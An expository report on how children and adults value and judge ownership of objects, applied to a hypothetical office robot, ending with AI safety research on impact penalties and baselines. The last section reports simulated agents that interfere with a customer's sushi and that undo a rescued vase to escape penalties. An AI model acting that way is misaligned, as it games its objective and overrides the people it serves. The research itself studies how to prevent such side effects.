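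*Preschoolers and the Endowment Effect* (Da Silva, Moreira and Da Costa, 2014) reports an experiment with 141 Brazilian children aged 4 to 6. Each child brought a toy from home, and the experimenter lent them a similar one. After about 25 minutes of play, 78% chose to keep their own toy rather than trade it. When the experimenter asked about swapping their favourite toy for the borrowed one, 74% showed the effect, and 70% did when he asked about trading their next Christmas present for it.

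These percentages are weak evidence about ownership. Nobody assigned the toys at random, so some children may have already liked the toy from home better, or expected trouble from their parents if they gave it away. Some children had also owned their toy for some time, although many parents had bought one specially for the experiment. The children did not have the Christmas present yet, so a child who refused that trade may just have been hoping for something better than a toy car.

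Random assignment avoids most of these problems. In *Mine is better than yours*, Hartley and Fisher (2018) gave children randomly chosen toys. Typically developing children clearly preferred the toy they had received and seldom traded it, while autistic children did not favour theirs and often traded. Both groups were highly accurate at tracking which toys belonged to whom, so a person can know what is theirs without valuing it more for that reason.

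It is less clear how general the effect is among young children. Gelman and Echelbarger cite experiments in which 2- to 4-year-olds received one of three identical objects and liked that one best. Goulding, Atance and Friedman (2018), in *An Ownership-Advantage in Preschoolers' Future-Oriented Thinking*, cite other studies that found no preference for owned things, and see little evidence that children have special regard for their possessions apart from attachment objects and stuffed animals. Both papers cite a 2016 experiment in which 3- and 4-year-olds rated their own toys more highly after making a self-portrait than after making a picture of a friend or a farm. Perhaps the effect is real at that age but depends on whether something has drawn the child's attention to herself.

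Economists also disagree about what the adult results mean. A common explanation for the gap between sellers' and buyers' prices is that losses hurt more than equal gains please. *Is the Endowment Effect Real?*, a forum post on the dispute, points out that the gap might have nothing to do with ownership, and that calling it an "endowment effect" assumes that ownership causes it. Trading experiments with children avoid the problem of prices, but a child who likes two toys equally may keep the one she has just to avoid the effort of trading.

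The effect is also not universal. Da Silva and colleagues mention a study in which Hadza hunter-gatherers in Tanzania did not show it, and suggest that the social pressures of a communal group may explain why. The evidence gives a robot no good reason to assume that Ben treasures his mug merely because he owns it. The robot still mustn't throw the mug away, but it shouldn't assume that people are as attached to everything they own as a child is to an old blanket.

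### What making a thing adds

Children often treat the maker of an object as its owner, and they also like an object more if they made it. Researchers call this the IKEA effect, after the furniture that customers assemble themselves. In a 2018 study by Marsh, Kanngiesser and Hood, which Gelman and Echelbarger describe, children preferred a toy they had made to an identical one they had not. Handling the toy or drawing a picture of it did not have this effect.

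The 2018 study found that neither the amount of effort nor putting the toy on display changed how much children valued it, according to Marsh, Gil and Kanngiesser (2022), in *The Influence of Collaboration and Culture on the IKEA Effect*. They think that making a thing gives people a feeling that it is theirs, and that this feeling makes them value it more.

To test this, 128 five- and six-year-olds, half in Bristol and half in Pune, built small foam monsters. The day before, each child had divided 10 coins between a monster of the same design and another toy to show how much each was worth. On the second day, the children sat in pairs and built either one monster together or one each. They then valued the monster they had built and an identical one they hadn't. On average, they gave the monster they had built 1.06 coins more than they had given the monster on the first day, and the identical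 one 0.27 fewer, a difference of 1.33 coins out of a possible 10. When asked which they liked better, 81 children chose the one they had built, 32 chose the other and 15 said they liked them the same.

British children did not value a shared creation less than one they had made alone, contrary to what Marsh and colleagues had expected, and the effect did not differ significantly between the two countries. The loss of one jointly made object can therefore matter to several people. If two of Ana's colleagues had built a lopsided model bridge together, the robot could not assume that each cared only half as much about it as a sole maker would.

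The effect extends beyond toys. Gelman and Echelbarger describe an experiment in which children ate nearly twice as much of a salad or dessert when they had prepared it as when someone else had prepared an identical one. By age 6, children also prefer pictures that contain their ideas to pictures that contain their labour, so a page of rough notes might matter to the person who had the ideas even if someone else wrote them down.

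### Famous owners and rare things

Gelman and Echelbarger give the example of a plain white bag that Neil Armstrong used on the Apollo 11 mission to the moon. His widow found it in a closet after he died. They write that the bag, discoloured with dirt, was "perhaps even edging toward trash" judging by its looks. A robot clearing out that closet could have made the serious mistake of throwing it away.

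Children also value objects for their history, at least when a famous person owned them. Gelman, Frazier and colleagues (2015), in *How much are Harry Potter's glasses worth?*, asked 4- to 12-year-olds how much people would pay for objects that looked alike but had different histories. On average, the children priced a flag pin belonging to the experimenter's father at $98 and one belonging to President Obama at $62,657. These figures aren't realistic market prices, since the $98 average for an ordinary pin suggests that the children knew little about money, and a few very high guesses can raise an average. But by age 5, children consistently priced the famous person's things higher.

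But unlike adults, the children did not price original creations, such as the very first teddy bear, above ordinary counterparts. When researchers asked children what belonged in a museum, preschoolers chose famous people's possessions, kindergartners added original creations, and only fourth-graders added things with personal associations, such as a grandfather's baseball glove. Younger children may still care about family keepsakes, because a thing can be precious to a family without belonging in a museum. But the late appearance of personal associations suggests that public judgments of value may be a poor guide to Ana's reasons, which are personal.

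A famous person's possession might be valuable because it is rare, or because people feel that something of the owner has passed into it. Rarity alone does matter to children. *Investigating children's valuation of authentic and inauthentic objects* cites a 2020 study in which 5- and 6-year-olds valued a rare comic book more than a very similar common one. To separate the two explanations, the paper compared heroes' possessions with villains'. Harry Potter's glasses and Voldemort's cloak are about equally rare, so children should value them about equally if rarity alone explains their value.

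The experimenters asked 67 English children aged 5 to 11 to give each object either one star or five. The children rated heroes' possessions higher than villains'. They rated villains' attractive possessions, such as Darth Vader's helmet, lower than similar things belonging to ordinary people. They rated heroes' cheap possessions, such as Spider-Man's rubber mask, about as highly as ordinary people's expensive ones, such as a cousin's gold mask. An item's rating fell if a villain had worn it just once, but didn't change significantly if a hero had.

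This is good evidence that rarity can't explain everything, but the ratings may partly measure whom the children liked. During the practice round, the experimenters explained five stars by saying that children "really like" the object. A child could dislike Voldemort's cloak and still know that a collector would pay a lot for it. In the 2020 study, children aged 5 to 8 rated both heroes' and villains' possessions above ordinary people's, but rated heroes' possessions highest.

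### What children think other people value

Gelman and Davidson also had the 3-year-olds choose for the researcher. The children who wanted their own old toy did not expect the researcher to want it too, so they understood that its special value was personal to them. Ana's robot would need to go further and recognise that somebody else may love a worn object that means nothing to the robot. None of the choices Gelman and Davidson describe involved an old toy that the researcher had loved for years, so a child could have got the researcher's preference right just by assuming that everyone else prefers new things.

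Some evidence suggests that preschoolers do not take the further step. According to Goulding and colleagues, earlier studies found that preschoolers do not expect other people to like what they own more than other objects, and readily accept that people can own things they dislike. In Goulding and colleagues' experiment, 120 children aged 3 to 5 looked at pairs of objects, one for children and one for adults. Some said which they would *have* as grown-ups, and others said which they would *like*. Three-year-olds chose the adult bicycle over the child's bicycle 63% of the time when asked what they would have, but only 20% of the time when asked what they would like. It seems easier to work out what a person will own than what they will care about, even when predicting one's own future.

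By age 4, however, children expect owners to care about losing their property. Nancekivell, Denison and Friedman (2020), in *Preschoolers recognize that losses loom larger than gains*, told 180 children aged 3 and 4 about a boy and two frogs that hopped away. One was his pet, and the other was a wild frog that he could keep if he caught it. In the first experiment, 60 children said which frog he would look for and how much he wanted to find it. Their answers averaged 3.15 on a scale from 1 (strongly favouring the wild frog) to 4 (strongly favouring the pet), where 2.5 meant no preference.

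The children might have picked the pet just because they associated it with the boy, so in the second experiment the story said that he wanted the wild frog as a pet too. Half of the 120 children said which frog he would try harder to find, and the others said which would be harder to find. Children who simply picked the frog they associated with the boy would favour the pet on both questions. On the question about effort, 4-year-olds favoured the pet, with an average of 3.37, while 3-year-olds averaged 2.77, which did not differ reliably from no preference. On the question about difficulty, the average was 2.28, also not reliably different from no preference. So the older children specifically expected the boy to try harder to find his pet.

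Nancekivell and colleagues acknowledge that people care about pets more than about most property, and they had begun testing with flowers to see whether the result generalises. A lost pet may also be hungry or in danger, so the boy has a reason to look for it that he wouldn't have for a mug. The story shows that 4-year-olds can predict an owner's concern from ownership when the property is a pet. It can't show whether they would distinguish between Ana's two rabbits, because she owns both.

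Preschoolers also think people aren't always allowed to swap identical objects. McEwan, Pesowski and Friedman (2016), in *Identical but not interchangeable*, ran three experiments with 312 children. In one, a character took one of two identical objects and left the other for a peer. Children accepted this if he took his own but not if he took the peer's. In another, they said the victim of a theft could take back her own property but not an identical object belonging to the thief. In the third, a teacher could give a child either an object the child had recently played with or another that looked the same. Participants were more likely to say the teacher should return the object the child had played with if the child owned it than if the teacher did.

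These are judgments about rights more than about value. If the robot broke Ben's mug and replaced it with an identical one, the swap would be wrong under the children's rule unless Ben had agreed to it, but Ben himself might not mind. McEwan and colleagues call owned objects non-fungible because the owner's rights cover that particular object. Ana's rabbit is non-fungible in the stronger sense that no copy would make up for losing it.

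### What children in foster care say about their things

Experimenters usually choose the objects and the questions. In a study of well-being, McAuley, Forrester and colleagues (2026) instead asked 26 children aged 10 and 11 in foster care in Wales to map the people, places, possessions and activities that mattered to them, and then to explain what they had included. All of the children lived in stable foster homes.

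One girl, called Alice in the study, began with the blanket she had had since birth. She had never washed it because it smelled like home to her. A boy called Warren drew the teddies that his mother and father had bought him when he was little and still lived with them. Sheila said that she did not play with her stuffed animals, some of which came from her birth mother and sister. She covered herself with them to have "something to hold on to".

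Other children named phones and games consoles, often because they used them to keep in touch with friends. McAuley and colleagues found that relationships were central to what the children said, and that possessions often mattered because of the people connected with them. The study can't show how common such feelings are among foster children, because it had only 26 volunteers and the social workers' selection favoured children in stable placements. It does show that a 10-year-old can explain in a sentence or two why an object matters to her. A tidying robot with a camera in Sheila's room would detect only a pile of toys that nobody played with, and might mistake them for clutter.

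### Five sources of hidden value

The experiments and interviews suggest five sources of hidden value, and one object can have several of them. A teddy from a parent may be both an attachment object and a link to that parent.

| Source | Example | What a camera might see | Would an identical copy do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attachment | Alice's blanket | Often wear or stains, but not the smell | No |
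| Labour | A foam monster the child built | Uneven work, or nothing if the maker followed a kit | Less well, for most makers |
| Distinctive history | The bag from the moon | Sometimes dirt, a dent or a mark | No |
| Scarcity | A rare comic book | A title or date that the robot could look up | Yes, if anyone can find one |
| Link to a person | Warren's teddies; the Queen's spoon | Usually nothing, unless there is an inscription | No |

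Of the reasons children value objects beyond their use, attachment is the most likely to leave a visible trace, because people handle what they love. But wear is an ambiguous sign, because children usually consider worn things less valuable than new ones. An object's link to a person is harder to see. The Queen's spoon was supposed to look exactly like its copy, and a teddy bear's appearance doesn't show which parent bought it.

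Of the five, scarcity is the easiest for a machine to check, because it depends on how many similar objects exist and not on anyone's private past. It is also the only one that a replacement can fully preserve. A rare comic may be expensive to replace, but another copy will do if the lost one had no personal meaning.

### The two rabbits

Ana's worn rabbit is valuable because she is attached to it, and perhaps because it links her to whoever gave it to her. If someone in her family once sewed an ear back on, that work may make the rabbit more valuable to them too. Scarcity adds nothing if shops still sell the same model. The new rabbit on the desk suggests that they do, though unsold old stock could look just as new. If the maker had stopped producing the model, both rabbits would be scarce, but only the worn one would have a history with Ana.

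The new rabbit may have no hidden value. Ana may have bought it for a niece, or as a spare, as the parenting website advises. A robot that recognised it as a spare might wrongly conclude that the old rabbit was surplus and throw it away. The new rabbit still has its shop tag on and nobody has slept with it, so to Ana it would not smell or feel like the old one.

A robot that knew nothing about Ana would probably predict her preferences the way the 3-year-olds predicted the researcher's, and guess that she wanted the new rabbit. That guess is sensible for most people and most objects, but the robot should change it once it learns that Ana has a long history with the worn rabbit. Wear alone doesn't show this, since Ana could have bought the rabbit at a jumble sale last week.

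The kind of object is weak evidence of whether someone treasures it. In the study of infants, about two-thirds of the treasured objects were stuffed animals, but the share of stuffed animals that are treasured may be much smaller, because a child may have twenty soft toys and love only one. A single worn toy on an adult's office desk is presumably more likely to be treasured than one of twenty in a toy box, but none of these experiments measured how much more likely.

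A robot could learn more by recording where each object came from and who handled it, but Ana's colleagues might not want it to. Gelman and Echelbarger describe a study in which 4- to 10-year-olds and adults judged whether it was all right to track possessions with a mobile GPS device. The children thought mostly about how useful it would be for finding lost things. The adults thought it was wrong to track things that belonged to someone else.

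## Theories of ownership and the cost to the owner

A robot that has stored "mug: Ben" still can't determine whether it may look into the mug, wash it, glue its handle back on or put it in a cupboard. What it may do depends on what ownership is, and psychologists disagree about how people think of ownership. The five main accounts differ in what they predict and in how easy they are to program.

### Belongings as part of the owner

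On one account, people treat a belonging as an extension of its owner, who controls it much as they control their own body. If so, people should judge acts on property and acts on bodies alike. The Association for Psychological Science describes an experiment in which someone did something to a girl's hair or her teddy bear. Children and adults judged the two cases alike, accepting the act when the girl approved and rejecting it when she didn't.

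This fits the account, but it would also fit a general rule that whoever has authority over a thing decides what happens to it, and two things can both follow that rule without one being part of the other.

Smith-Flores, Doerksen and colleagues (2025), in *Children consider costs to owners when reasoning about ownership transgressions*, raise a different objection. They argue that if belongings are like body parts, people should find every kind of interference with belongings unacceptable, and children don't. But people distinguish between kinds of bodily interference too. Tapping a stranger on the shoulder is less serious than cutting off their hair, and nobody needs permission to pull someone out of the path of a bus. Nancekivell and Pesowski (2023), in *Ownership as an extension of self*, defend a version of the theory based on what owners have invested in a thing and how far they control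 it. They add the owner's welfare to explain when people uphold ownership and when they override it, which brings their account closer to those based on costs and benefits.

### Learned rules and naive theories

Ownership might instead be a set of social norms that each culture creates and hands down. Friedman explains that, on this view, distant societies have similar rules because they found similar ways to divide control over valuable things. If so, children's judgments should vary between cultures and come to match those of the adults around them. Smith-Flores and colleagues cite a 2019 study in which children from different societies behaved differently towards other people's property when the owner was away.

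Some of what children believe is hard to explain this way. In *Why Children Believe They Are Owned* (2023), children said that parents own their children, while adults mostly denied it. Parents watching the experiment were surprised, and often told the experimenter that they hadn't taught their children this. The paper suggests that children think only things that can't make their own choices can be property, and notice that adults make most choices for them. A defender of the norm account could reply that children have learned a real norm and applied it too broadly, perhaps because they hear adults say both "my son" and "my car".

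In *Ownership Matters* (2019), Nancekivell, Friedman and Gelman proposed a third account, that people have a naive theory of ownership. A naive theory is an everyday framework of causes and explanations for one subject, which children develop early and revise with experience. In this one, ownership creates an invisible connection between a person and an object, which people use to predict what owners will do and feel. They consider the theory separate from naive psychology, the framework people use to explain actions in terms of beliefs and desires.

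Preschoolers can distinguish owning something from wanting it. Noles and Gelman (2014), in *You can't always want what you get*, told 4-year-olds about owners and non-owners who either wanted a gift or didn't. The children named the owner correctly whatever the characters wanted, although their judgments of desire and ownership subtly influenced each other. Smith-Flores and colleagues cite another study in which preschoolers expected owners to take and use their own things even when they preferred somebody else's. A robot that assumed each object belonged to whoever seemed to like it most would therefore get some owners wrong, for example if Ana loves a mug that Ben owns but finds ugly.

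### Competition and cooperation

Boyer (2022), in *Ownership psychology as a cognitive adaptation*, criticises the last two accounts. He calls the norm account ad hoc, and argues that a naive theory of ownership relies on prior assumptions about possession and ownership that themselves need explaining. He proposes that feelings about ownership come from two evolved systems, neither specific to property. One handles competition for resources and exists in many species, and the other handles cooperation that benefits everyone involved, such as sharing and trade. Together they respond to cues in a situation and produce intuitions like "this is hers".

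Biologists often model the competitive part with the Hawk–Dove game, which shows how respect for possession could evolve without any rules. Suppose that two animals meet over food worth 4 points, and that the loser of a fight loses 10. If both always fight and each wins half the time, each averages (4 − 10)/2 = −3. If every animal defends what it already holds and otherwise gives way, nobody gets hurt, and an animal that is the holder half the time averages 2. An animal that always fought would average only 0.5 among them, because it would get 4 when it held the food but average −3 when it attacked a holder.

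Boyer's account predicts that people will have the same intuitions about ownership even for things they don't own, and he applies it to bus seats and places in a queue. The account is useful for an office robot because an employee may care about their usual chair even if the company owns it.

Several of those who replied to Boyer argue that two systems aren't enough. In *The recursive nature of ownership intuitions*, Shechter, Gilead and Bereby-Meyer (2023) point out that legitimately owning one thing can make a person seem the legitimate owner of another, and that people form such views within relations of power. The children who gave Ben everything on his own lawn reasoned roughly this way. Tummolini (2023) argues that concepts of ownership can develop as a by-product of curiosity, as people explore what they can do with things, and uses reinforcement learning to describe how. In his response,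 *Ownership psychology, its antecedents and consequences* (2023), Boyer treats social norms of property as partly a product of ownership psychology. If he is right, the norm account partly reverses cause and effect.

### Strawberries in the office kitchen

Blazsek and Heintz (2025), in *Is Mind-Reading Involved in Ownership Judgments?*, tested whether people judging ownership use mind-reading, meaning that they infer what others intend, believe and know, as well as following norms. In their first study, 307 adults each read one short story in which somebody took a cheap item. In one story, Sarah finds a bowl of strawberries in the kitchen at work, either in the middle of the table next to the salt and pepper or at the side next to a cell phone. In another, a train passenger leaves a newspaper behind, either when he gets off the train or with the rest of his belongings.

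| How the item was left | Said taking it was wrong | Said the taker now owned it |
|---|---|---|
| As if nobody was keeping it | 16% | 70% |
| As if somebody was keeping it | 70% | 38% |

Blazsek and Heintz argue that no society could have a separate norm for every such arrangement, so readers must have worked out what the first person intended. This argument is convincing on this point, but once readers had worked out the intention, one general norm against taking what somebody means to keep would produce the same answers. The study therefore shows that people need mind-reading to apply norms, not that they could do without norms.

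The second study (310 adults) varied whether the taker knew that the item was free to take. More people thought taking it was wrong when the taker didn't know (31% against 11%), but the taker's knowledge made no reliable difference to who they said owned it afterwards.

The third study used 629 adults and some invented norms. In the fictional country of Mebusia, for example, custom gives people in green coats either the window seat or the aisle seat, and Hans takes the window seat as a man in a green coat approaches. Across the study's three stories, 67% of readers condemned a character who knowingly broke the norm, and 45% condemned one who broke it unknowingly. When the character kept to the norm, 18% condemned one who knew about it and 30% condemned one who didn't. Knowledge therefore made violations look worse and compliance look better. Pooling the groups hides this pattern, and Blazsek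 and Heintz report no significant effect of knowledge in the pooled data.

The answers about ownership are harder to interpret. Readers most often named a character as the new owner when that character had knowingly broken the norm (80%), which Blazsek and Heintz attribute to noise. They also concede that some participants may have read "own" as "have". If so, many of the 38% in the first study may have meant only that the taker was now holding the object. The answers about wrongness don't have this problem, and they are closer to what a robot needs to know before it picks something up.

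### Working out wants from actions

A person who guesses that the strawberries' owner will come back for them needs some idea of how wants lead to actions. Psychologists call one mathematical version of this idea the naive utility calculus. Smith-Flores and colleagues give it as

U(p,o) = R(o) − C(p)

Here p is a plan, o is the outcome the person expects from it, R(o) is the reward of that outcome to them, and C(p) is the plan's cost to them in time, effort or money. The utility U is the reward minus the cost. In the model, people choose the plan with the highest utility, and rewards and costs differ from person to person.

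An observer who knows someone's rewards and costs can use the formula to predict what they will do. More often, the observer sees what they did and has to work backwards. In Smith-Flores and colleagues' example, someone walks to a distant coffee shop when there is one around the corner. Suppose the short walk costs 1 point and the long one costs 5. If the walker chose the better plan, then R(far) − 5 is at least R(near) − 1, so the far shop's coffee must be worth at least 4 points more to them. Had they gone to the near shop, the observer would have learned only that the far shop's coffee was worth at most 4 points more to them, so they might still have liked it better.

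The same reasoning can reveal hidden value. Suppose Ana leaves her worn toy rabbit in a hotel. She would lose 6 points by going back for it and 1 point by buying the same model in a nearby shop. If she goes back, the worn rabbit must be worth at least 5 points more to her than the copy. This inference holds only if she knows about the shop and has no other reason to return to the hotel. Most owners also never face such a choice while anyone is watching.

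### Whose loss it is

The formula has no term for ownership, because anyone who acts has rewards and costs. Pesowski and Powell added one in 2023 with the theory of privileged utility. As Smith-Flores and colleagues describe it, owning a thing means having an exclusive link to the rewards people expect from it. If someone else takes, damages or uses it, the owner bears the cost.

One simple way to measure the owner's loss is to compare how much their best plan is worth before and after the act. Suppose Ben's morning coffee is worth 5 points to him from his mug and 3 from a paper cup, and making it subtracts 1 point either way. His best plan is worth 4 points with the mug and 2 without it, so if a robot throws the mug away, he loses 2 points every morning until he replaces it. If Ana borrows the mug overnight and washes it, he loses nothing. If the robot throws away Ana's worn rabbit, her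 loss continues even after she buys another, because the copy is worth less to her.

Tying the rewards to one person changes how an observer judges someone else taking the object. If Kris eats Bailey's cookie and enjoys it just as much as Bailey would have, the total enjoyment is the same as if Bailey had eaten it. Under privileged utility, there is still a loss, because people expected Bailey to enjoy the cookie.

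The account can also explain why people own things they dislike. Ben could sell an ugly mug, lend it out or keep pens in it, so it can benefit him even if he doesn't like it. The theory has more trouble with something he dislikes, can't use and couldn't sell. He would lose almost nothing if a robot threw it away, so the theory seems to imply that doing so would hardly be wrong. Many people would still expect the robot to ask first. A defender could count Ben's lack of say in the matter as a loss, but if any objection counts as a loss, it is hard to think of a result that would refute the theory.

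The theory also has to include benefits over a long enough period. A tenant gets most of the daily benefit of a flat, and someone who borrows a drill gets all of its benefit while they have it, but neither is the owner. The owner's benefit comes later or in another form, such as rent.

If ownership were part of reasoning about minds, children who understand minds better might also judge ownership better. In Rochat and colleagues' study of seven groups of children, scores on a false-belief task, which tests whether a child understands that people can believe things that aren't true, did not correlate with how the children chose owners. *The role of age, theory of mind, and linguistic ability* (2018) calls this result suggestive, but points out that using a single task gave the study little power to detect a link. The result is therefore only weak evidence against treating ownership as part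 of naive psychology, especially since the naive utility calculus mainly requires understanding wants and effort, which a child can do before understanding false beliefs.

### Does a bigger loss make an act worse?

Smith-Flores and colleagues tested privileged utility with 72 children aged 3 to 8 and 72 adults. Each participant heard six stories in which one character did something involving another's property. They rated each action good or bad with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, then chose a large or small thumb to show how good or bad it was. Together, the two choices gave a rating from 1 (very good) to 4 (very bad), with a midpoint of 2.5.

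| What the non-owner did | Examples | Children's mean | Adults' mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| No transgression | Looked at a ball; thought about a teddy bear | 2.21 | 2.02 |
| Minor transgression | Touched crayons; drew on a notebook | 3.19 | 3.08 |
| Severe transgression | Took a water bottle home; ate a cookie | 3.59 | 3.50 |

All the differences between the three kinds of act were statistically reliable in both groups. Older children judged the severe acts more harshly than younger ones did, but rated the minor acts about the same.

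Privileged utility predicts this order, but the experiment did not isolate cost. The severe acts took something away or used it up, while the minor ones left it with its owner. A child who had simply learned that stealing is worse than touching would give the same ratings without thinking about the owner's loss. The categories also don't match cost exactly, since ink in a notebook may be permanent and a water bottle that was taken can be returned the next day. The children's ratings rose by 0.99 from no transgression to minor and by only 0.39 from minor to severe. This might mean interfering with property at all matters more than how much the owner loses, although ratings near the top of a four-point scale have little room to rise.

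Smith-Flores and colleagues acknowledge that other theories could allow some gradation, but argue that only theirs clearly predicts that the gradation will follow the owner's loss. They also considered whether the children simply disliked acts such as drawing on notebooks, whoever did them. In a follow-up that was still under way, 22 children judged the same kinds of acts by owners and by non-owners.

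| Kind of act | By the owner | By a non-owner | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.73 | 2.36 | 0.63 |
| Minor | 2.27 | 2.77 | 0.50 |
| Severe | 1.86 | 3.48 | 1.62 |

The children clearly cared who did the severe acts, but this doesn't favor one theory of ownership over another, because every theory predicts that eating your own cookie is better than eating someone else's. If the difference between how the children judged owners and non-owners measures the cost to the owner, then minor transgressions cost no more than looking or thinking, whereas the theory requires them to cost more. This may be due to chance, since there were only 22 children.

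A cleaner test would keep the act the same and vary how much the owner loses. Kris could eat Bailey's only cookie or one of twenty, or somebody could take home a toy that its owner loves or one that she has outgrown. Smith-Flores and colleagues suggest varying an object's personal importance in future work. That version would be the most useful for Ana's robot, because throwing away either rabbit is the same act on the same owner's property.

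Another result they cite fits more than one theory. In a 2020 study, children were more willing to take something its owner had found than something its owner had made. Perhaps losing an object is worse for an owner who made it, as the experiments on the IKEA effect suggest, or perhaps makers have put more of themselves into their things.

### Repairs nobody asked for

If interfering with someone's property is wrong because of the owner's loss, then interference that helps the owner should be acceptable even without permission. According to Smith-Flores and colleagues, Stonehouse and Friedman (2021) found that children and adults think it acceptable to repair or replace someone's broken property without the owner's knowledge.

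*Fixing others' property* (Stonehouse, 2019) reports five experiments with 480 children. In each story, the owner of a broken object left for a minute and another character did something to it. Children aged 3 to 5 said that fixing the object was good but moving it was bad. Those aged 4 to 6 found fixing or replacing it more acceptable than moving it or even looking at it. The relationship between the two characters didn't matter. Children also found fixing the object more acceptable than painting it in a preferred colour, which suggests that they distinguish between improvements almost anyone would welcome and those that depend on taste.

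These results are better evidence for a cost-based theory than the ratings of touching and stealing, because repairing an object interferes with it far more than looking at it does, and the children still preferred the repair. A simple rule against handling other people's things would predict that they preferred looking. The norm account can still explain the results by adding a norm that allows helpful repairs, and the extended-self account can explain them now that Nancekivell and Pesowski have added welfare to it.

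The exception for repairs is risky for a robot that can't recognise hidden value. If it judged only by condition and function, it might see Ana's worn rabbit as broken and swap it for the new one on her desk, and Ana would lose the one she cares about. The robot could safely glue the handle back on Ben's mug if it did the job well, but it should be much more reluctant to replace things than to repair them, and should ask before repairing anything whose wear might matter to somebody.

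### What a program would need

A programmer could write some version of all five accounts, but they need different information and produce different kinds of answer.

| Account | What the program would work out | What it would need as input |
|---|---|---|
| Extended self | How closely a thing is linked to a person | Who made it, looked after it and controlled it |
| Social norms | Whether a local rule forbids the act | The rules, and the facts that decide which rule applies |
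| Naive theory | Who is connected to the thing, and what follows | The object's history, and principles for how ownership begins, passes on and ends |
| Competition and cooperation | Whose claim others will respect | Who has the thing, who had it first, and who shares or trades with whom |
| Privileged utility | How much the owner would lose | Who the owner is, what they would have done with the thing, and what each outcome is worth to them |

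Norms are the easiest to program but the most likely to leave cases uncovered. For example, nobody will have written a rule about strawberries beside a cell phone. Boyer presents his account as a computational model, so it should be programmable in principle, but someone would still have to specify how much each cue counts when the cues conflict. The naive theory needs the same kind of detail about its principles.

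Privileged utility has an equation that gives an amount, whereas several of the other theories would mostly give a yes or a no. A robot needs an amount to decide whether clearing a desk is worth the risk of a mistake. But the equation doesn't identify the owner, so the robot would first have to infer that from cues such as testimony, permission and an object's history, and then estimate rewards that nobody can observe directly. Computer scientists have built algorithms for inferring rewards, though usually without considering who owns the object.

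Any such program would also have to handle disagreement between people. In *People Have Systematically Different Ownership Intuitions in Seemingly Simple Cases* (2024), Zhang, Bloom and Jara-Ettinger asked 120 American adults about simple events in which ownership might pass from one person to another. People agreed about some events and were sharply divided over others. A second group of 120 overestimated how much people agreed. In a third experiment, with 130 adults, differences over who owned a thing predicted differences over whether it was acceptable to use, alter or destroy it. A program that learned the average answer could therefore give a confident answer in a case where people are evenly divided. Asking Ana wouldn't necessarily help, because she might be sure the mug had become hers while Ben was just as sure it hadn't.

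## Formal analysis and simulation of penalties for changing the world

To apply privileged utility, a robot has to know who owns each thing on Ana's desk and what the owner would lose. With an impact penalty, it doesn't need to know either. The designer reduces the agent's reward in proportion to how much the agent changes the world or its own future options. Designers hope that an agent penalized for every large change will leave the worn rabbit alone without knowing that anybody loves it.

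Arbital's *Low impact* explains that penalizing side effects in general is appealing because "have fewer side effects" may have a simple core that an agent could learn from a manageable amount of training. A list of bad effects to avoid has no such core, because what counts as bad or important depends on human values.

### The penalised reward

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the agent's reward at each step as

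r(s, a) − β · d(s′; b)

Here r(s, a) is the task reward for taking action a in state s, and s′ is the resulting state. The baseline b is the state the designer compares s′ with, the deviation measure d quantifies how far apart the two are, and β sets how much that difference matters.

In the example of the robot and the vase, the straight route earned 4 points and the detour 2. If breaking the vase makes d equal to 1 and the detour leaves it at 0, the robot takes the detour for any β above 2. A hand-written penalty for breaking the vase would have the same effect, but this term also covers the laptop that the designer forgot to include.

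Penalizing irreversible changes lets a robot break eggs when the reward for an omelette is large enough to outweigh the penalty, but keeps it from breaking a vase to save a couple of steps. A flat ban on irreversible changes would be simpler, but the robot could never make an omelette.

### What to compare the world with

The obvious baseline is the state in which the agent started. This works if the agent is the only thing causing changes. Otherwise, the agent is also penalized for what other people do. Krakovna and colleagues tested this in a simulated restaurant where a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer. Agents with a starting-state baseline and a relative reachability penalty (explained below) took the sushi off the belt. If the customer had eaten it, the agents could no longer have reached any state in which the sushi still existed, and they would have been penalized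 for that. Similarly, a robot with this baseline would have a reason to stop Ana from throwing away the delivery box herself. Researchers call this fault interference.

To avoid interference, the designer can compare the world with what would have happened without the agent. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017) proposed an early version, which compares the world with one where nobody ever switched the AI on. Later work usually uses a world where the agent is on but does nothing. Since Ana would have thrown the box away anyway, the robot is no longer penalized when she does.

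This inaction baseline can create a different fault, called offsetting. Suppose a vase is about to fall off a conveyor belt and the agent earns 50 points for rescuing it. Without the agent, the vase would have broken, so an intact vase counts as a deviation and the agent receives a penalty at every step. It can keep its 50 points and stop the penalties by putting the vase back on the belt, as some agents did in the 2018 experiments.

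*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the stepwise inaction baseline, which is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing instead of its *last* action. The agent is then penalized only once for each change, when it makes it, and gains nothing by undoing it later. But comparing the two states only one step after the action misses delayed damage. If the agent puts a vase on the conveyor belt, the vase is still whole one step later, and by the time it breaks, the broken vase is part of the baseline. So the agent also has to simulate what would follow from both the actual state and the baseline state if it did nothing more.

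Even with these simulations, the stepwise baseline can fail to make an agent prevent harm it has set in motion. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent is penalized for the vase when it opens the door, because nobody closes the door in the simulation. It then has no reason to close the door, though it would have one under an inaction baseline that runs from the start.

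Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, suggest that it is good to undo a step on the way to the task, such as opening the door, and bad to undo the task's result, such as rescuing the vase. None of the baselines they reviewed could distinguish these cases. They also point out that doing nothing isn't always safe, for example when the agent is driving a car. Doing nothing is safe at Ana's desk, so the desk is a fairly easy case for these methods.

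### How to measure the difference

One way to measure deviation is to ask how hard it would be to get back to the baseline. The trouble is that this measure reaches its maximum as soon as the agent does anything irreversible, so breaking a hundred vases costs no more than breaking one. Krakovna and colleagues' alternative, relative reachability, looks at every state the agent might want to reach:

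d(s′; b) = (1/|S|) · Σₓ max(R(b; x) − R(s′; x), 0)

S is the set of all possible states, |S| is the number of states, and the sum runs over each state x. R(s′; x) is the reachability of x from s′. In a world without chance events, it equals γⁿ, where n is the number of steps on the shortest route from s′ to x and γ is slightly below 1. If there is no route, R is 0. In the undiscounted version γ is 1, so R is 1 for any state the agent can still reach, however long that takes. The formula gives the average loss of reachability and ignores states that have become easier to reach.

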